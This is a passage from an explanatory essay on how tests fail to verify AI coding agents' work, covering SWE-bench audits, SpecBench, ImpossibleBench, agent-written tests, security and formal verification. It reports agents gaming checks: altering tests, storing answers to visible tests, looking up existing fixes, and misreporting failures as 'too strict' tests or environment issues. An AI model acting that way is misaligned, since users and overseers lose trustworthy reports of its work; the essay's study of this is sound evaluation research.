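Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for such gaps by having GPT-4o write additional tests, which they ran on each agent's patch and on the human fix. Where the two behaved differently, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300, with some tasks in both. Among patches for these tasks that had passed the original tests, 92 of 584 (about 16%) were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 (28%) in Lite. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they aren't rates for either benchmark as a whole.

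In one of these tasks, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values in either of two columns. The original test used data with values missing from both. An agent's patch passed that test, but the function stopped with an error when only one column had missing values.

Some of the false passes came from the program the benchmark uses to read test logs, rather than from the tests themselves. It misread some logs, for example when the entry for a test ran over two lines. With a corrected version of the program, *UTBoost* found 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had recorded as passing. The new tests had already caught some of these.

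*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, searched much harder for wrong patches that pass the tests. It covered all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. For each fix, the researchers had GPT-5 write tests for related code that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the human fix, and further tests to reject any that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 20%. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

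In one task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Any of them would fail if someone had stored the password as a number. The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not others.

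New tests can be wrong too, especially if they require a patch to copy some detail of the human fix. The researchers found tests like this on 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before calculating the 20% figure. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Nearly all of the difference between 1% and 20% therefore comes from how thoroughly each team checked. A reported rate of false passes depends partly on the second check, and a still more thorough one might find more.

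In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to each human fix so that it behaved differently, then ran the original tests on the altered versions. On 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered version passed. They then wrote 1,014 new tests, keeping only those that the human fix passed and at least one altered version failed. These tests reduced the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, which is substantial, though less than the drop in *SWE-ABS*.

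Their main example is another Django task, which required changing how one function formats special characters. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, has to undo that formatting before it can work, so the human fix updates both. One agent updated only the first and passed because no test ran the two together.

The share of *passing* patches that are wrong is lower than *f*, the share of *wrong* patches that pass. The best agent in *SWE-ABS* solved 394 of the 500 tasks according to the original tests and 311 according to the strengthened ones, so 83 of its passing patches, or 21%, were wrong. If the 106 patches that failed the original tests were also wrong, the agent produced 189 wrong patches, and 44% of them passed the original tests. Most of its passing patches were right, much more because the agent was good at the tasks than because the tests were good at catching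 its mistakes.

### Wrong patches and unwanted patches

A patch can do everything the report asks for and still be unwelcome. It might be three times as long as necessary, or ignore the project's conventions, which makes the code harder to maintain. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, meaning accept it into the project.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that four experienced, active maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its tasks. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They worked much as they would in their normal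 reviews, but without knowing which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change, so METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect. It divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

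The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the first two make a patch wrong, so the "half" in the headline is not a rate of false passes and can't be compared with the 20% from *SWE-ABS*. But The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons varied between models. For instance, METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

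Patches that failed the tests were rarely good. METR also had maintainers look at 31 of them, covering 27 tasks, and the maintainers considered the patch good on only one task. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that on this benchmark a failed test is much more informative than a passed one.

The study probably makes the agents look worse than they would be in practice. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch several times before a project merges it. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not treat its results as a limit on what the agents can do. The five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old. However, the study was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to overlook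 missing tests, which a real patch normally has to include.

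## When the agent works towards the tests

A test suite becomes less informative when an agent can see the tests and keeps changing its program until they pass. Many programs can pass the same tests, and only some of them do what the user wanted. Suppose the delivery function has two tests: a $150 order should ship free, and a $40 order should cost $5. The correct function passes both, but so does one that gives free delivery on anything over $50, or one that returns zero for a total of exactly $150 and $5 for everything else.

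A programmer who hadn't seen the tests would be very unlikely to write that last version, but an agent adjusting its program to fit them might. Aiming at the tests can therefore raise *f*, the chance that a wrong program passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Image models can do it too, by exploiting the learned judges that score their pictures.

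Automatic search can make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that had a coding agent produce many versions of a C compiler and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a held-out set. The search program instead kept a version that didn't compile anything. It had stored the right answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones.

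### SpecBench

SpecBench is a benchmark in which agents build 30 programs, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). For each program, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test combines all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

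Zhao and colleagues measure the difference:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, so its Δ was 65 percentage points.

The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models, about 2,000 times in all. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

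Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, they give 27 points and apply the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. They report an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

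The typical gap stayed above zero however many times the agents revised their programs, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an earlier study, in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. The success rate on the visible measure was 26 points higher than on the real one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come early, and later steps increasingly improved only the visible score.

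### Reward hacking or honest failure

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a gap shows only that the program is faulty, not that working towards the visible tests caused the fault. Getting features to work together is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that was trying to meet the specification could also do worse on the held-out tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of the problem, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

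Several of SpecBench's own results fit honest failure at least as well as deliberate exploitation of the tests. Models that scored lower on a general-knowledge exam had larger gaps (Δ) between their visible and held-out test results. They passed about as many visible tests as the stronger models but fewer held-out ones, as one would expect if they could build the parts of a program but not a working whole. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the code for each feature worked by itself but couldn't share information with the rest, which they write was not deliberate. A small Δ can also be misleading, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

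Carlini's C compiler is a particularly awkward case for Zhao and colleagues' reading of the gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for C compilers and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Its developers had never used SpecBench, so they couldn't have been working towards its visible tests. Almost all of the gap came from tests that check whether the compiler reports an error when given an invalid program. These make up 61 of the 299 held-out tests, so a compiler that translated every valid program correctly but never reported an error would have a gap of about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler's main test suite contained only valid programs, which explains why nobody noticed the defect. That is a good reason to test error reporting, but it also means that the gap measures missing tests as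 well as reward hacking.

Another experiment gives their reading some support. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. This suggests the agents could already combine the features but hadn't done so because no visible test required it. However, that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, perhaps because the agents couldn't do the work. A clearer experiment would have the same agents build the programs from the specification alone. If their held-out scores were no better without the visible tests, working towards those tests could not explain the failures.

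Some definitions of reward hacking don't require intent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, counts neglecting qualities that nobody measures as reward hacking. By that definition, the database is an example if the agent neglected the connections between features because no test covered them. The program is equally misleading to a user who sees only the visible pass rate, whether the agent cheated or couldn't do the task. But the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because telling an agent not to cheat won't help if it doesn't know how to do the task.

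### Deliberate shortcuts

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated deliberate shortcuts by changing the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the specification. They told agents to follow the specification, which meant failing the tests, so any pass required a shortcut. Some agents altered the tests, while others tailored their programs to pass them.

More capable models generally took more shortcuts, although newer Claude models took fewer than an older one. SpecBench shows the opposite trend, which is another reason to think that much of its gap comes from something other than shortcuts. The tendency of more capable models to take more shortcuts may also be changing. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier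 Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to take shortcuts, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Instructions can greatly reduce how often agents exploit shortcuts. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), agents working on two sets of programming tasks tried to exploit information that revealed the solution in 56% to 91% of attempts. When told to solve the problem independently, they tried this in no more than about 14%. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions worked much better on short exercises than on changes to real projects. Asking agents to look for reward hacking in their own work is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues had agents do this after each improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 79% to 59% on the graphics-chip tasks, but rose from 44% to 65% on a set of tasks such as scheduling and packing.

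### When the agent writes the tests

If a project has no tests, the agent often writes its own, and these can repeat its misreading of the request. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how writing a program first affects the tests a model writes for it. They collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short programming tasks, excluding those that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, and had the models write tests for them. The models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when they started fresh with only the task description.

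The researchers suspect that the difference came from the tests' expected results, because it didn't come from the number of tests or how many lines of code they ran. A model that saw both the program and the task description did only about two points better than one that saw the program alone, so it seems to have relied mainly on the program to determine what was correct. Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately kept ones that were hard to find.

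Agents can also understand a specification and still write weak tests for it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. It then ran these suites on *mutants*, copies of the correct application with one deliberate fault each. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models each caught less than 40%.

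The agents often tested each main function but not unusual inputs or combinations of inputs. For example, one specification said that a search command had to accept several files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one, so its tests missed a mutant that ignored the second file. Misunderstanding the specifications can't explain most of the misses. About 96% of Opus 5's tests accepted the correct application, and programs that it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. Sol did hardly any better when it could run the correct application while writing its tests.

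The 55.5% does not estimate how many ordinary bugs an agent's tests would catch, because Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to break a single requirement, and most mutants are each caught by only one reference test. Real bugs may be easier to find. But the specifications were much more detailed than most projects' documentation. When Sol had to work from the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, its score fell from 25.5% to 4%.

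Agents that write more tests don't necessarily solve more problems. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 84% of the tasks and solved 74%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2% and solved 72%. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, though 27 of them were tasks it had previously failed. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks when told not to write test files, but these differences could be due to chance.

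Many of these files were not really tests. For the tasks Opus 4.5 solved, its files had about four commands that printed a value for every one that compared a result with a requirement. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but it can't make a test fail. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests, so the study doesn't show how they would do without any tests.

### Remedies and their limits

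Held-out tests make it much harder for an agent to tailor its program to particular cases. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, shortcuts almost disappeared, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance, but they could still take other shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that no outright exploit passed all of the held-out tests on clearly specified problems, but it calls such tests "not foolproof", partly because they can have gaps too.

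Held-out tests can also become targets. If a developer has an agent write 100 programs and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the developer is selecting for success on those tests. Telling the agent about every failure has a similar effect. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) recommends giving the agent an input that fails and the requirement it violates, but not the test's code. The agent could still fix only that case and leave the underlying fault, so an unbiased final score requires some tests that were never used to choose a program or give the agent feedback.

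Someone other than the program's author can write the tests, such as another session of the same model. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and test them. A separate session, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the program. The builder's tests caught 85% of 46 deliberate faults on average, while the second session's caught 95%. For instance, the builder's code handled repeated payment requests correctly, but its tests didn't check whether this still worked when the same user logged in again.

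Nearly all the improvement came from two of the three services. The builder's programs were correct every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether a separate tester would catch the builder's own mistakes. Tests by GPT-5.5, from a different company, caught only 85% of the faults. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that using a different supplier doesn't guarantee better tests. *TestSuiteBench* supports this, since the combined suites of three models still missed 41% of the mutants.

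A separate tester can also make mistakes. Only about 1% to 2% of the testers' tests in Sion and April's study were themselves wrong, but one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program. Even after the researchers corrected a fault in their own test-running software, the second session's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

Randomly generated inputs are hard to prepare for because the agent can't store answers to cases that don't exist yet. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a computer checks it on many random inputs. For the bill splitter, one property is that the shares add up to the total. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote such tests for ten programs, including compilers and databases, mostly from their documentation. Maintainers confirmed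 65 new bugs.

How well this method works depends on the inputs it tries and the properties it checks. In tests on compilers, an established random testing tool found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. Some properties are also hard to check because the output doesn't reveal them, such as whether a program has erased a password from memory. A property can also be too weak. For example, checking that the shares of a split bill add up to the total would not catch a program that charges the whole bill to one diner.

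Mutants can show where a test suite is weak. If someone changes `>=` to `>` in the correct delivery function and every test still passes, the suite needs a test at exactly $100. But some changes don't affect what a program does, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no procedure can identify all of them. Mutants also need to resemble real bugs for the results to mean much. A mutant made from existing code can't reveal a feature the programmer forgot to write.

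Mutants can even reinforce a mistake in the original program. Suppose the agent has misread the request and written `>`. Changing this to `>=` creates a mutant that is correct. To catch it, the agent adds a test that expects a $5 charge on a $100 order. The suite now scores higher but rejects the correct code. Preventing this takes someone who knows what the charge should be, and *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people still need to check the expected results in AI-written tests.

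## Requirements that tests leave out

Before anyone can write a useful test, someone has to decide what the program should do. Usually a person writes down part of what they want, and then a programmer or an agent turns part of that into tests. For example, the owner of an online shop may expect customers to keep their saved addresses when the checkout page changes, but not think to say so. Whoever writes the tests may also skip something the owner did ask for.

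*TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, calls a requirement *explicit* if the request states it and *implicit* if it does not. Leaving a requirement implicit does no harm when the person asking and the person doing the work have the same background. A programmer who has worked on the shop for years will probably keep the addresses without a reminder. An agent that has never seen the shop may lose them, and then the fault may lie in the request. *TestJack* also suggests that agents may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because training that rewards passing tests does not reward behaviour that no test checks.

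Existing tests don't always make up for what a request leaves out. In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) had a language model repair known bugs in Java programs. They first assumed that the failing tests would show well enough what the code should do. One function had to read a number from text and return a whole number if the text had no decimal point. The test used only 4.5 as input, so a patch that treated every number as a decimal passed. The researchers concluded that a person is still needed to correct such patches.

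### "Make checkout faster and friendlier"

Suppose the shop's owner gives an agent exactly this request. It contains, or takes for granted, requirements of very different kinds:

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Customers still pay the right amount | Testable now |
| Saved addresses still work | Testable now, if someone thinks of it |
| Checkout is faster | Testable once someone decides what to time and how fast it must be |
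| Checkout has fewer steps | Testable once someone decides which steps can go |
| Error messages are helpful | Partly testable once someone decides what they must contain |
| The page feels friendly | A matter of judgement |

"Faster" could refer to how quickly the page loads, how long the payment takes, or how long a customer spends filling in the form. The owner might require at least 95 of 100 test purchases on an ordinary phone to reach the confirmation page within two seconds of pressing "Pay". A computer can check that, but an agent could meet the requirement by showing the confirmation before the bank has approved the payment, which the owner didn't want.

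"Friendlier" is harder to define precisely. The owner could require every error message to name the field that needs correcting. A computer could check for the name, but not whether the message sounds patient or condescending. The owner could also show the new page to half of the customers and count how many complete their orders. That takes time and real customers, and a pushy page can raise sales without being friendlier.

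*AM-Bench* (2026) sorts the gaps in a request by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints, and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. In the checkout request, the goal is ambiguous. The context is missing if the shop has two websites and the owner doesn't say which one to change. The request also leaves out constraints, such as whether the agent may remove the fraud check. Removing it would make checkout faster, so a speed test would pass.

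Agents often guess instead of asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague instructions for managing live computer systems, in 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents. When it was unclear which system or file an instruction referred to, the agents tended to act on the wrong one.

Agents can do much better when they ask about missing requirements. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. They gave the agents incomplete requests and ran acceptance tests on the finished software. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, passed all the tests on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask the client questions, and on 49% when it could ask them before starting. With the complete requirements, it passed 75%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed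 67% after asking questions.

The client in these experiments was an AI model that had the complete requirements, and a second model checked its answers. A real shop owner may not have decided yet what "friendlier" means. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged only after the first quarter of the conversation, so clients may not be able to supply everything at the start. Li and colleagues also left out design jobs that were hard to judge objectively, so their pass rates apply to work that someone had already turned into tests.

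### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

When a program's tests don't match the request, they can reject good work as well as accept bad work. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software projects, was meant to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified, but it turned out to have many such mismatches. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests.

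In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The audit is undated, but it was out by 9 July 2026, when the software company Hyrax (2026) discussed it.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

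- Agents based on Codex investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a careful reader of the code could fill. A researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before looking at the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

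OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, and sorted most of the problems into four groups:

1. *Overly strict tests* require details of the code that the instructions don't mention, so they reject many programs that work.
2. *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
3. *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
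4. *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space but whose hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Low test coverage is the only fault that mainly lets wrong work pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the pipeline labeled it the main fault on 4.1%. The other faults mostly cause tests to reject work that follows the instructions.

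An earlier audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found clear examples of tests that pass incorrect programs and tests that fail correct ones. In one task, people with an invitation had to be able to register on a forum without an email address, but the tests always supplied an address, so a program that still required one would pass. In another, a rule called "is not one of" had to be true when a value was missing from a list. The tests preserved an old bug and checked for the opposite result, so a correct program would fail.

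OpenAI had a stake in the result. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in one independent ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in a check described in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. An AI judge examined agents' patches for 30 of the tasks, and by its verdicts SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. OpenAI's count may be low, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

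The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain part of this. Some agents may also have known what they needed to do to pass the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models which had seen that benchmark's problems in training did better, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. Hyrax cites a study by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

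The benchmark has a newer version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) lists it under the subtitle "A Cleaner, Harder-to-Game Coding Benchmark".

### Security, maintainability and appearance

Ordinary functional tests check that a program does what its users need. Security also depends on what the program does when someone tries to abuse it. A program that imports documents from archives might handle every normal archive correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the program's folder.

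*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) measured how often agents leave such security holes. It removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents rewrite it, in 450 tasks of different sizes. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden functional tests checked whether the new code worked, and hidden security tests replayed an attack on the running program.

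The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests on only 25.1% of the tasks, the highest rate, and the other models did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. For most models, more than two-thirds of the working programs were open to the attack.

In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a Java program that imports data from uploaded archives. The model also wrote 33 checks and fixed a fault they exposed, and the program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the program read the files with a library's default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. An attacker may be able to use this to run code on the server, and the program failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe settings and passed. *DualGauge* (2025) found a similar pattern in other agents: incomplete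 defences often passed the agents' own tests.

These figures don't show how often agents write insecure code in general, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured difficult ones. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on a different set of 48 tasks. When told to check that its code behaved as specified, Claude Code produced working code 94.2% of the time and code that was both working and secure 86.7% of the time. But its code for six of the tasks was insecure in all five attempts, so trying again would not have helped.

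When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed both sets of tests rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The reminder helped least with weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data the program may reveal. An agent can't work out from general knowledge of secure programming which customer details the shop's staff should see.

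Functional tests can also penalise safer code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model given security requirements wrote a program that rejected passwords shorter than eight characters. The program failed a functional test that used the password "pass1".

Some security checks can be run as code, such as the replayed attacks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but passing one shows only that a particular attack failed.

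Automated tools can check only part of maintainability. They can find duplicated code, unused variables and very long functions, but they can't measure whether the next programmer will understand the design. Poor code quality was one reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed their tests.

A computer can measure the contrast between an interface's text and background or detect that one element covers another. It can also compare a screenshot with an approved one, which shows that something has changed but not whether the change is an improvement. Judging whether the page looks good requires people, or a model trained to imitate their opinions.

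### When nobody knows the right answer

For some programs, nobody knows what the output should be. People often run a simulation or analyse data because they don't know the answer, whereas someone who knows a shop's pricing rules can work out what any order should cost. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program "non-testable" if it has no test oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if finding the right answer is too difficult in practice.

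*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the *test oracle problem* as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It describes several partial solutions. A crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program is for. An earlier version of a program can show what its unchanged features should do, and an independently written program can provide answers for comparison, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. When no such source is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

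Running without crashing is weak evidence that a scientific program is right. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write 220 physics simulations and repair them using only the error messages. After these repairs, 83% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulations started without an immediate error. Of the 220, 43% ran and closely matched the intended physics, while 40% ran but differed from it substantially. Some of the wrong simulations left out a heat source or started from the wrong conditions but still produced plausible pictures.

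The researchers converted each program back into equations, compared these with the equations the request called for, and reported any differences to the model. This reduced the share of simulations that ran but had the wrong physics from 39–40% to 28–31% across three models. The method works only if a person or another model can first supply the right equations.

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still find errors by comparing several runs of the same program. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates this with a program that finds the shortest route between two points. Checking that no shorter route exists can be very hard. But if every road is two-way, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 km one way and 31 km the other, at least one answer is wrong.

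The same idea works for data analysis. Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate a shop's average order value, and the program mistakes the first order for a row of column headings. Given orders of $20, $40 and $90, it ignores the first and returns $65. The tester moves the $90 order to the top of the file, which shouldn't affect the average, and the program returns $30. The tester now knows the program is faulty, without having worked out that the correct average is $50.

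A different relation might miss the fault. If the tester doubles every price, the average should double too, and it does, from $65 to $130. Barr and colleagues give another example, a function that calculates powers of *e* (about 2.718). Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, because *e*^0.3 × *e*^−0.3 = 1. But a function that returns 1 for every input also passes, as does one that calculates powers of 2.

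The relations can also be wrong. For instance, the relation that the distance there equals the distance back may not hold in a city with one-way streets. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people often have to guess the relations, and describes optimisation as a rare exception because mathematics supplies many that are certain to hold. For example, giving a factory the option of using more material can't lower the highest profit it could make.

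No relation can show what the owner meant by "average order". A program that includes cancelled orders and one that leaves them out could both pass every check above.

### Plans, explanations and reports

Coding agents also write text that nobody can run, such as plans, explanations of their code and reports on what they have done. Some of the statements in it are easy to check. If an agent reports that all the tests pass, the user can run them again, and can check a log of the agent's commands to see whether it ran them. A computer can also check that the files named in a plan exist, but it can't check a statement that the new design will be easy to extend.

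An agent can describe a requirement correctly and still fail to meet it. In *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues had each agent question a client. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the code met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the answer about it was correct, and 34% to 68% of the time when the answer was wrong. A correct answer is therefore useful evidence that the code meets the requirement, but for 6% to 8% of all the requirements, the answer was correct and the code failed.

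Agents' explanations of their failures can also mislead. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed attempts from their benchmark. When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes left the code unchanged on the grounds that "the test is too strict". DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave "an environment issue" as the explanation without running the project's build scripts to check. A user could check DeepSeek's explanation by running those scripts, but would need to know how strict the test should be to check Kimi's.

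## Proving code correct against a written specification

A passed test covers one input, whereas *formal verification* uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets a specification on every input the specification covers. The specification must be written in a logical language with exact rules, so a request to "split the bill fairly" would have to be made precise before a computer could prove anything about it.

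A formal specification usually has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes what must be true of the result. For the bill splitter, they could be:

- Precondition: the total is a whole number of cents, and there is at least one diner.
- Postcondition: each diner gets one share in whole cents, the shares add up to the total, and no two shares differ by more than a cent.

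Suppose the program divides a total of *T* cents by *n* diners, which gives a whole number *q* and a remainder *r*. It charges *q* + 1 cents to *r* of the diners and *q* cents to the other *n* − *r*. For $100 split three ways, *q* is 3,333 and *r* is 1, so one diner pays $33.34 and two pay $33.33. The proof that the shares always add up takes one line:

*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = *T*

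This proof holds for a bill of any size, whereas trying every case up to $1,000 and twenty diners took 1.9 million runs and left larger bills untested. The version that rounds each share to the nearest cent can't be proved correct, because its shares don't always add up to the bill. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck trying to show that they do, even if they had never thought of splitting $100 three ways.

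The proof doesn't cover a bill with zero diners, because the precondition excludes it. The program could crash on that input and still be formally verified.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Some verification tools, such as Dafny and Verus, turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and give them to an automatic solver. If the solver can't find a proof, the programmer can add intermediate facts to help it. With Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it.

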